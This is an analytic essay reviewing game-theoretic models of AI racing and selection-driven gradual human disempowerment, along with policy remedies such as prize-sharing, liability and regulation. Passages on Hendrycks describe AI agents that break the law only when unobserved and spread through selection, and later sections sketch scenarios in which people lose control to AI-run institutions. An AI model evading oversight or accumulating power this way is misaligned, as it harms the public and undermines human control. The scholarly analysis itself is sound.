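A single choice between building and pausing leaves out the option of going more slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed rate *g*. If *g* is one half, safety advances half as fast as a firm going at full speed.

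There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the safety line. Above the line, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the risk generally grows with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm with capability *A*₁ and a rival at *A*₂ earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA*₁ − *βA*₂)

where *α* measures how much its own progress helps it and *β* how much its rival's progress hurts it. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when they advance together.

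Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the safety line. If both race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, they move at speed *g* and their profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*), with no danger, so racing adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to their growth rate. Fudenberg and Koh compare this gain with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms do better by racing, and they will race even if each would have matched the other's restraint.

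A leader has worse options if its rival will always race. Slowing to the speed of safety reduces the leader's growth by (1 − *g*)*α*. If the rival slowed too, it would do less damage to the leader's profits, which would restore (1 − *g*)*β* of that growth. Slowing down alone is still worthwhile if the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

These two cutoffs separate three regimes. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, they are:

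| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

In the table's equilibria, each firm's strategy depends only on where the firms and the safety line are now, not on how they got there.

The units of time are arbitrary, but if one unit is ten years, profits grow by about 10% a year in a race and 5% a year under pacing, and the cutoffs are hazards of about 5% and 10% a year. Growth could be much faster in a young industry. If racing made profits grow by 60% a year and pacing by 30%, pacing would become an equilibrium only if the hazard reached 0.3 a year, or roughly a one in four chance of disaster every year. This condition is demanding because the firms care only about their own profits. As Fudenberg and Koh note, firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would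 find it easier to hold back.

### What a leader loses by slowing down

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, where racing and pacing are both equilibria. One firm is on the safety line and leads by 0.1, so its profits are about 35% higher than its rival's. It considers pacing until the rival catches up, which would take 0.2 units of time, or two years on the scale above.

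If the rival never stops racing, the leader will have to resume racing once they are level. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so the leader prefers to race. But if the rival starts pacing as soon as it has caught up, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, which is 7% more than racing. Because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, slowing down has the higher expected value if the leader thinks there is more than a 17% chance that its rival will join in.

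This result depends on the lead being small. With a lead of 0.2, the leader would need 48% confidence that its rival will reciprocate. Once the leader earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival, slowing down at once is worse for it than racing forever, even if the rival is certain to reciprocate. This is because, in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level, so the leader has to give up its whole lead. A government that favored mutual restraint might well refuse it on those terms. The leader would give up less under an agreement that slowed both sides and preserved the gap, but the follower would have to accept second place.

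Firms also have to start holding back early. Existing systems above the safety line remain dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up means continued risk as well as lost growth. In the simplest case, danger jumps to 0.9 as soon as the leading firm crosses the line, then stays at 0.9. If two level firms had raced beyond the line for more than about 15 months, on the ten-year scale, they would no longer find a pause worthwhile, and they would race even under the "pacing" strategy.

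Faster safety research makes it easier for firms to hold back. If safety advanced at three quarters of racing speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. Patience also favours pacing when the risk grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

### The threat of a future race

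Firms that remember the past can support pacing by threatening to race forever once either has cheated, the kind of threat Nash described. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, level firms on the safety line can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each values pacing forever at least as much as racing forever.

The limit on the hazard matters because the threat to race has to be credible. When the danger is moderate, a firm's best reply to a rival that races is to race too, so it would carry out the threat. If the rival reacts instantly, a firm that cheats never gets ahead, and both end up racing instead of advancing safely together.

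When the danger is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium from a level start on the safety line is an endless race, even if firms remember past moves and use promises and threats. Cooperation also isn't always good for safety. For some payoffs, two firms can both do better by taking turns to develop at a dangerous speed than by pacing.

Cheating becomes profitable when rivals find out late. A company can have a capability internally for some time before it deploys a product that reveals it to rivals. During this deployment lag, *L*, a cheat can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap, so the cheat earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

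For a constant hazard between the cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag. In the example, that maximum is about 0.09 units, or ten and a half months on the ten-year scale, for a hazard of 0.6. It rises to about 0.61 units, or six years, for a hazard of 0.9. A higher hazard makes a lead gained by cheating less valuable because the cheat has less time to enjoy it. Above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag.

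But a race is still possible. Fudenberg and Koh find that with a deployment lag, joint racing is always a Nash equilibrium, however great the danger, meaning neither firm gains by changing its whole plan alone. The firms start level, so if one slows while the other races on, the racing firm alone determines how far the leading system is ahead of safety.

Learning late that a rival has stopped looks even worse in a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), where firms can stop only once and can never restart. Danger comes from developing more powerful systems rather than from having them, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition has a definite limit, because at some point a firm would want to stop even if it were the only one still developing. Its rival can then stop first, knowing that the firm will follow.

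That limit can still be much too high. In one of the paper's examples, two rivals compete for shares of a growing prize. A firm whose rival never started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, whereas two active rivals can go as far as 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high. If a firm takes long enough to learn that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

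### Why danger restrains some players and not others

In Tan's model, a player that waits does not change the probability of catastrophe, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader's own pause lowers the risk by keeping the leading system closer to the safety line, and the leader benefits even if its rival does nothing in return. A larger hazard makes the pause more valuable, which deters the leader from pressing ahead.

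But it deters only the leader. A follower's speed doesn't change the danger until it catches up, so it always races. Two firms that are level are in the same position as Tan's players unless each responds to the other. The RAND model and the essay are closer to Tan's than their conclusions suggest. In both, pausing alone achieves nothing, and greater danger helps only because it makes keeping to mutual restraint better than breaking it.

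| | Tan | Abraham and colleagues | *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | When to deploy | Baseline or accelerated pace | Build or pause | Any speed, at every moment |
| **Rival's behaviour** | Already racing | Chosen freely | Chosen freely | Chosen freely, and can change |
| **If both hold back** | Not considered in the decision to preempt | AGI arrives without the extra danger | No superintelligence | Profits grow more slowly and safely |
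| **Does holding back alone lower the danger?** | No | No | No | Yes, for a firm that is ahead |
| **Can a rival respond to cheating?** | No | Only in the repeated version | No | Yes, at once or after a lag |
| **Effect of greater danger** | More cases in which players deploy at a loss | Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium | Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium | Pacing becomes an equilibrium, then racing stops being one |

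The disagreement with Tan is therefore mostly about facts. If a developer would release AGI tomorrow regardless of what anyone else did, his calculation applies to its rivals today. If developers are still watching each other and have years of work left, the other models describe them better.

### Can belief in a race cause one?

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. In the RAND example with *c* = 25, two governments will both hold back if each sees a 70% chance that the other will, and both will have chosen correctly. If commentators and advisers lower that estimate to 60%, both will accelerate and each will find its pessimism confirmed, even though the technology and the danger are the same. Persuading both governments that the race is unstoppable therefore helps to make it unstoppable.

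*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, comes close to formalizing this argument. In the model, each firm suspects that its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, and the danger is already high enough that each would stop if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational, because each thinks the other is too likely to be a crazy type. With an intermediate level of trust, both an immediate stop and an endless race are possible. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

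At intermediate levels of trust, faster news about a rival's stop can rule out an immediate stop, because each firm becomes more willing to wait for the other to go first. If the news arrives even faster, an immediate stop becomes possible again.

This is a strong argument against treating inevitability as a neutral forecast, but it applies only where there are two equilibria, one in which both sides race and one in which both hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back, so pessimism doesn't cause the race.

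Even where belief does matter, a government can't escape the race by changing only its own beliefs. If it stops believing in the race while its rival still does, it gets the worst result of all. Both have to change their expectations, and each has to know that the other has. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that racing is in nobody's self-interest because international cooperation is a better alternative, but the models support that conclusion only for governments with good reason to expect cooperation. This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification, which gives a country grounds for trust that don't depend on what anyone says.

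A company's public support for a joint pause is weak evidence that it would keep to one. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Companies would say this in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both they prefer a joint pause to a joint race. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, they would then be tempted to cheat.

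It's also unclear how much talk of a race changes expectations. These models start from a given level of trust and don't explain where it comes from. Governments presumably learn more from a rival's spending and new systems than from its slogans. If so, changing the rhetoric alone would achieve little.

### What the optimistic models leave out

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that no firm ever wins outright, however large its lead, so a firm that cheats always faces a rival that can punish it by racing. If the first company to reach some level of AI could permanently dominate everyone else, the threat of a future race would lose its force as firms approached that level, and competition at that stage would look much more like Tan's model. The most important difference between the two sides is probably whether such a level exists, which game theory can't settle.

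The firms also know how dangerous their technology is and agree about it. The countries in the RAND model likewise share one assessment of risks and benefits. Real developers are uncertain about the danger and disagree about it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses 15% as its estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome and warns that the studies behind that figure are very uncertain. When developers disagree, the less worried side can decide the result. Suppose one firm thinks the effective hazard is 0.9 and its rival thinks it is 0.4. The rival believes it does better by racing even if everyone else would pace, so it races whether or not the first firm is willing to cooperate.

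Most of these results also cover only two players. Fudenberg and Koh say the argument in *Racing to Ruin* for a definite limit to competition extends to more firms, but it relies on every firm seeing immediately when another stops. It is also harder to trust that every rival will hold back when there are more of them. If a firm has five rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five will is only 59%. In the RAND example, that would be too low to justify holding back if a single defector were enough to start the race.

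Finally, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety advances at the rate *g* without using anyone's resources. In practice, safety research takes skilled staff and computing power that a company could use to get ahead, and each company would prefer its rivals to do the research. If safety advanced at only a tenth of racing speed, the lower cutoff in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and pacing would only just remain an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. Pacing would also mean an almost complete halt, since firms on the safety line can move only as fast as the line does.

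## The argument that selection erodes human values over time

The racing models are about the risk of a sudden disaster, while the slower slide into a society that nobody chose depends on differences in growth. If the firms, states and AI systems that drop kindness, leisure and human control grow a little faster than the rest, they eventually hold most of the world's wealth, and the things they dropped become rare. Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* describes a version of this, but other writers have explained the mechanism more precisely.

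Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-wrote the earliest racing model, gave two versions of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Both involve minds that run on computers and can copy or alter themselves. In one, the minds buy better components to do more and more of their thinking, much as a company outsources its accounts, until the resulting system is highly productive but contains no conscious minds. In the other, they stay conscious but lose their taste for art, jokes and friendship. Bostrom suggested that people evolved some of these tastes because they advertise intelligence and health. An artificial mind might prove its abilities more efficiently, for example by letting a buyer inspect them. A mind that works all the time can then afford more copies of itself than one that spends time on leisure.

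Bostrom presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. He thought a society could prevent it by taxing the joyless minds and subsidising the others, but only under a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-maker. Without one, he argued, whoever opted out would outgrow everyone else.

### Selection among AI agents

Bostrom's minds may never exist. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents that companies use and adapt to their own needs, as they already do. He relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

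- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

Natural selection requires variation, retention and differences in how fast variants spread, but it doesn't require genes. AI agents will vary because companies give them different goals and limits. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, or at least reuse their data and designs, so new systems retain some traits of the old. Customers and rivals copy the agents that work best, so some spread faster.

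Hendrycks then asks which agents would spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, and has a few extra options. It may rarely use them, but they give it an advantage when it does, and other companies copy it. Hendrycks calls the resulting behaviour selfish, meaning that it helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends anything. AI populations could also evolve much faster than animals, which have long generations, because they might go through thousands of versions in a year.

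The three conditions imply that selection will act on AI agents, but not that it will favour bad ones. Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology, web browsers, is rather encouraging. Internet Explorer died out because it was slow, unstable and insecure, and its successors were better. Selection served users because they chose which browser to use. The law-breaking agent is different, since its victims have no say in which agent the company uses. So the direction of selection depends on whether the people who choose an AI system are also the people it can hurt, and whether they can tell when it is hurting them. This is an empirical question, and the answer will vary between markets. Some simulations have found that competing for customers or votes makes AI systems less honest, which suggests that customers and voters can themselves choose badly.

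### How long it would take

Suppose that firms which hand all their decisions to AI make up 10% of the economy, and that people run the rest. If the AI-run firms grow by a factor of *w*₁ each year and the human-run firms by *w*₂, the ratio between the two sectors after *t* years is

(10/90) × (*w*₁/*w*₂)^*t*

If the AI-run firms grow 12% a year and the rest of the economy grows 10%, they make up about 21% of the economy after 50 years. If they grow 30% a year instead, they make up about 76% after only 20 years.

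| Growth of AI-run and human-run firms | AI-run share after 20 years | AI-run share after 50 years | Time until AI-run firms have half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 10% | 14% | 21% | 122 years |
| 15% and 10% | 21% | 51% | 49 years |
| 30% and 10% | 76% | Over 99% | 13 years |

The size of the growth advantage therefore determines how much time governments have. In the first row, they could debate the problem for several decades and still have time to act. In the last row, most of the time before AI-run firms had half the economy would pass within two or three election cycles.

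The Price equation, a general formula for how traits spread, shows what each of Lewontin's conditions contributes. If *p* is the AI-run share and *w̄* the growth factor of the whole economy, then in this example the share changes each year by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*w*₁ − *w*₂) / *w̄*

The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures variation and is zero if every firm is alike. The difference *w*₁ − *w*₂ is differential fitness. In the fastest case, the formula gives 0.09 × 0.2 / 1.12, a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the first year.

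This assumes perfect retention, meaning that no firm ever changes how it is run. The full equation has a second term for differences between earlier and later versions, and that term can cancel the first. Suppose that each year about 14% of the AI-run sector, measured by size, returns to human management after a scandal, a lawsuit or a change of owner. The AI-run share then stays at 10%, even if the AI-run sector grows by 30% a year and the human-run sector by 10%. Hendrycks is right that any resemblance between versions lets selection operate, but if the resemblance is weak, changes between versions may cancel the effect of selection.

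A constant growth advantage is also a strong assumption. The advantage could shrink if AI-run firms take the easiest opportunities first, or run short of electricity as they expand. But human-run firms might also copy them, which would speed up the change.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In the fastest case, the human-run firms' share has collapsed after 20 years, but the firms have grown to nearly seven times their original size, so it isn't obvious that anyone is worse off. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain why people would be worse off.

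Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't work without people. The paper considers this second reason more important and easier to overlook, because nobody has ever seen it fail. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, which mostly comes from wages, is about 70% of GDP. A government needs workers to tax and officials to carry out its decisions. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

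Now suppose AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all of this work. Firms replace their workers, so wages shrink and consumers have less influence over what the economy produces. As the government comes to rely on taxes from AI profits, it has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and it can police them with machines that don't refuse orders. Culture also loses a safeguard. Ideologies that ruin their believers have usually died out with them, but an ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could survive even if it ruined the people who believed it.

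No AI system has to want power for this to happen. Each firm or ministry is only following its own incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second when resources are scarce. Land doesn't grow with the economy, so if firms obtained it in proportion to their size, the human-run share of land would fall from 90% to 24% in 20 years in the fastest case. People who had to bid against AI-run firms for land and energy could become unable to afford food even as the economy boomed by every usual measure.

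The main evidence that governments stop listening to people they no longer need comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that such governments are more independent of their citizens. The analogy is reasonable but not conclusive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still is one, so established institutions can apparently survive a change in the source of a government's income. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in its army, so its example may not apply to a government that doesn't.

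Saying that the loss would be permanent is a further claim. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegating decisions doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, who may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They want a separate argument for each step, from handing over authority to losing any realistic way to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues explain the first steps in fairly close detail and the last step in much less. They also say that intervention is still possible, so they hold the weak form of the inevitability thesis.

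### Taxing the growth advantage away

A government that wanted to stop the process could tax AI-run firms until they grew no faster than human-run firms. If AI-run firms grow 30% a year and human-run firms 10%, a tax that took two thirds of the AI-run firms' annual growth would make the two rates equal. The AI-run share would then stay at 10% for as long as the tax lasted.

But the tax also slows the economy. If two countries start out identical and only one collects the tax and spends it on public services, the other's economy is 3.7 times as large after 20 years. AI-run firms then have 62% of the two economies combined, even though the first country's policy worked perfectly at home. Kulveit and colleagues regard such taxes as a stopgap mainly because the competition between firms becomes a competition between states. If only some countries adopt the taxes, the most powerful economies may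 end up in the countries where people have the least influence.

The pressure between states depends on the same growth advantage as the pressure between firms. At 12% against 10%, the country without the tax is only 4% richer after 20 years, and many governments would accept that gap to keep people in charge. The smaller the advantage, the more time governments have and the less the remedy costs.

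States also compete differently from firms. A firm with high costs goes bankrupt, but a country whose economy grows slowly becomes relatively poorer and can survive like that for centuries unless a stronger country conquers or coerces it. The argument for selection between states therefore needs another empirical premise, that economic size gives a country power over others. If defence is much easier than attack, a slow-growing country can keep what it has, though fear of falling behind may still persuade its government to drop the tax.

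### Can good values copy the winning strategy?

The tax is expensive because it protects human management by making the best-performing firms less productive. Perhaps people could hand over the work and still get what they want from it. This hope rests on what Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), called the "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that an actor with good values can do whatever a ruthless competitor does to gain resources, and then spend them on good ends. If people start with most of the world's wealth and have AI systems that really work for them, they should keep most of it. Christiano offered this as an approximation and discussed many ways it could fail.

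The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard does none of the guarding, yet the guard's work still serves the parent's love for their child. Similarly, AI could do all the work in an economy that still served human ends. The 76% in the worked example may therefore measure only who manages, since the AI-run firms might belong to pension funds and pay for schools.

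Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the assumption may fail in important ways. Some values take resources to uphold. An actor that won't lie or exploit anyone has fewer options than one that will, as with Hendrycks's two agents. An actor that has to keep fragile human bodies alive has to defend something its rival doesn't, and one that stops to ask whether it is doing right loses time. Carlsmith's extreme case is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Other actors gather resources for some further purpose, and a locust never has to stop gathering to pursue one.

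A milder version of the argument doesn't depend on locusts. Suppose two groups of owners both have AI-run firms that earn 30% a year. One group begins with 90% of the wealth and spends enough on the things it cares about that its wealth grows at only 25%, while the other reinvests everything. The second group catches up after 56 years. The spenders could avoid this by postponing their spending, but if they postpone it for as long as anyone is competing with them, they may never spend at all. Even if they don't postpone it, they would be more than 250,000 times richer after 56 years than when they started, so it is hard to say they would be ruined. They have a serious problem only if the other group can use its wealth to take theirs.

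Carlsmith's distinction also affects which remedies could work. If all the competitors dislike where competition is taking them, each has a reason to want an agreement, and he is optimistic that many such cases can be solved. But a locust prefers its own victory to the alternatives, so that outcome isn't lose-lose, and no bargain will persuade the locust to stop. The others would have to prevent such actors from arising or from becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this, and he finds it frightening, since an authority able to do it could also become a tyranny or stop the world from changing. Much of the selection argument therefore falls outside the inevitability thesis as usually stated.

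### Property and law as part of the environment

Selection favours whatever does well in a particular environment, and a firm's environment consists largely of law. In a rich country, a factory that employed children might well undercut its competitors, but the authorities would close it.

The same is true of Hendrycks's law-breaking agent. Suppose a crime brings in 10 and has a 20% chance of leading to a fine of 40. The expected fine is 8, so breaking the law is profitable and the agent spreads. If the fine rises to 60, the expected fine is 12 and the law-abiding agent does better. But a clever agent may break the law only when nobody is looking. If that cut its chance of being fined to 10%, the expected fine would fall to 6 and crime would be profitable again. The argument therefore rests on another empirical premise, that enforcement won't keep up. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination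 could thwart selection, though he says it would have to be unprecedented.

Property rights could do even more than the tax. If AI systems can't own anything and the law protects shareholders, the growth of AI-run firms makes people richer, even if few of them work. A government could give every citizen shares in these firms, which needn't slow the firms down as the tax does.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that owning a company means little if its decisions are too fast and complicated for any owner to follow, and that ownership hasn't always preserved power. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and lost their power to entrepreneurs. But this is an example of relative rather than absolute disempowerment, since many aristocrats stayed rich for generations. Humans could probably live with the same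 outcome, provided the state kept enforcing their property rights after it stopped needing humans.

### Would people let it happen?

Many people would object to the erosion of their values long before it was complete. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences, accuses Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He says the feedback loops they describe only ever make things worse, and that they treat people as onlookers. In his view, disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects larger conflicts over AI, perhaps between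 people whose income depends on it and people it has displaced, and he thinks they could slow, reverse or redirect its spread.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it. They reply that pressure in one area spreads to the others. Citizens might use the state to protect their wages, but companies that profit from replacing them will spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion. Protest gets harder as the police acquire better AI. They also doubt that the economy, the state and culture can keep one another in check. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs, for example, those people come to depend on the government, which then has power over them and less need of their taxes.

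Jedlička's history only partly supports his argument. He concedes that the early machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. But he only needs to show that the outcome is open, not that protesters win everywhere. The writers' strike is some evidence that it is open, because the studios couldn't ignore it.

He also criticises the assumption that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate more tightly, so he expects countries to diverge. This is plausible, but selection between states depends on such differences. If the more protective countries grow almost as fast as the others, the differences are a safeguard, because people in some countries will keep their influence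 and other countries can follow their example. If the protective countries grow much more slowly, they are in the same position as the country that taxed its AI-run firms.

The two sides are also closer on timing than they seem. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions respond to people, workers and voters have the most leverage now and will lose it as AI takes over their jobs. Resistance could still change the outcome, but people would have to organise before most of them had felt much harm.

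## Rules that change the outcome in the models

Each racing model contains numbers that a law or treaty could change, such as the runner-up's share of the prize or the loss from a failed deployment. Tan, whose model is the bleakest, expects little from voluntary pauses because they don't change those numbers. But he also calculates how much the numbers would have to change before rational players stopped racing to deploy unsafe systems.

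### Sharing the prize

Tan's players hurry because the follower gets almost nothing. In the earlier example, with an investment of 10, an 80% chance of success and a catastrophe that costs each player 100, someone deciding for both would wait for a prize of 62.5. If a treaty guarantees the follower a share, both of the players' own thresholds rise towards that figure:

| Follower's share | Prize at which players try to be first | Prize at which deploying is worth the risk |
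|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 53.6 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

At 40% the two thresholds meet, at the figure that someone deciding for both would have chosen. Tan's general formula for this share is

*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

which here is 20/50. Suppose the prize is 50. Without sharing, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 40% share, the leader expects −6 and the follower −4, and both get 0 if nobody deploys, so waiting is better whatever the rival does.

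The worse the catastrophe, the larger the follower's share should be, but it should never exceed half. At half, the follower gets the same prize as the leader without paying for the investment, so each would rather the other went first. They might then delay even a safe system. Tan would accept some excess delay because people can recover from late benefits but not from extinction.

The table also shows that modest sharing has little effect, so it matters whether the players trust the winner to share. If both think the winner is equally likely to keep or break a promise to share 40%, the expected share is only 20%, and the race starts at 20.8. A winner with the total dominance that Tan assumes could ignore any treaty.

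Who gets the money also matters. Tan suggests using a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away part of any enormous AI profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 to benefit humanity in general. If 40% of the prize went to the rest of the world and none to the rival, the race would again start at 20.8. A government that wants AGI for military superiority also can't easily give away 40% of that superiority.

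### Making the deployer pay

Liability works on the cost of failure. Suppose a player that deploys a system which fails has to pay a penalty *P*, on top of its own loss from the catastrophe. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel out. If the winner takes everything, the prize at which players try to be first becomes

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*P*) / *π*

A penalty of 100, equal to one player's loss, raises this from 12.5 to 37.5, the point at which deploying was originally worth the risk to the deployer. Raising it to 62.5 requires a penalty of 200, the sum of both players' losses. Tan calls this larger penalty the double liability rule.

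He says the penalty eliminates the suicide region, but that is true only by the joint standard, because the penalty also raises the deployer's own break-even point to 87.5. If the prize is between 62.5 and 87.5, a player will still deploy at an expected loss to itself for fear of being second. Unlike liability, prize-sharing eliminates this range.

Nobody can collect a fine after human extinction, so Tan wants the deployer to hand over collateral beforehand. The deployer would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. But his design needs less, because the penalty in the formula applies only when the system fails, whereas an uncertified deployer would be certain to lose its collateral. A certain loss of 40 deters a risk-neutral player as much as a one in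 five chance of losing 200. For a real risk of extinction, even the smaller sum would be far more than any company could post.

Bankruptcy also limits how well fines deter. A company with assets worth 30 can lose no more than that, so it will start racing at a prize of 20 however large the threatened fine. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested requiring developers to carry insurance and having courts award punitive damages for smaller AI accidents, set high enough to reflect the disasters that no court could compensate. This would help with companies but not with the United States or China, which no court can fine. Tan himself notes that a leader might think total dominance well worth the forfeited money.

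### Fewer firms, or a cautious public one

Governments could also change who is competing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms, regulating their resources, helping them commit to caution and setting up a cautious public developer can each improve outcomes "in some environments". In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda, one of the three, recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can develop AI both safely and quickly.

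A public project ordered to put safety first might reach AGI more safely itself, and in this model it would also make private firms more cautious. The second effect depends on the firms believing that the project will stay cautious. If the government seemed likely to panic about China and tell its laboratory to hurry, the project would do little except add another competitor.

Mergers have a similar problem with foreign rivals. *Should there be just one western AGI project* predicts that a single project would end racing among Western developers and might be easier to protect from theft. But the United States might then speed up or slow down, and China might speed up. The essay also raises the possibility that Western companies push one another to be safer, in which case a merger would remove that pressure. In Polborn's earlier model, extra competitors made players less reckless, so consolidation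 is probably the least well supported recommendation here.

### When regulation does harm

Rules can also be too strict. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, use an evolutionary model in which developers copy whichever strategy has been doing better. An unsafe developer skips precautions and works *s* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out its own gains. If somebody will win soon and take nearly everything, developers as a group do better with precautions when

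*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

but precautions spread through the population only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The bar for spreading is higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from any safe rival it meets.

If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two risk boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers skip precautions that would have left them all better off, so a rule requiring precautions helps. Above 78%, developers take precautions even without a rule. Below 33%, the rule does harm because it slows work whose risks were worth taking. A regulator that can't tell a 25% risk from a 40% one doesn't know whether its rule will help or do harm.

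In later papers, the same group looks for policies that fail less badly. In several of their scenarios, regulators can avoid over-regulation by rewarding safe developers, or by punishing only those that voluntarily signed a safety commitment and then broke it.

In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This describes a product failure that ruins its maker much better than it describes a catastrophe. If a disaster also harms outsiders, precautions become worth requiring at lower probabilities of disaster, but the developers' own incentives stay the same, so regulation helps over a wider range of probabilities.

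### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams generally take greater risks when they know one another's capabilities, but Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. These results seem to support opposite policies, secrecy in the first case and openness in the second.

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once. In the earlier table, making all capabilities public raised the risk for two bitter enemies from zero to 42%, because a leader who turns out to be only slightly ahead must give up almost all safety to stay ahead.

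Part of this comes from assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck to the model, so a slight lead brings only a slightly better chance of winning. Teams then gain less by cutting corners, and they compete less when they discover a large gap between them. Except in very decisive races, making capabilities public is often safer than letting each team know only its own. The model also allows the losers' systems to cause harm, which makes the race more dangerous, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

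But luck doesn't explain the whole conflict, because none of these teams can respond to what a rival does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 4 if both pace, 2 if both race, and 5 if it races alone. If the game is played once and A finds out that B is pacing, A learns only that it can get 5 by racing.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, and B will race forever once it finds out that A has raced. If A cheats by racing, it gains 1 in every round until B responds and loses 2 in every round after that. Cheating is profitable only if A gets away with it for at least eleven rounds. If the chance of another round is only 50%, B has to respond in the next round to make cheating unprofitable.

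Armstrong's teams learn how strong a rival is just before making a choice they can't revise, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what a rival has been doing while they can still respond. An agreement might provide the useful information without the dangerous kind if inspectors confirmed that each side was within the limit but didn't reveal how close it was to AGI.

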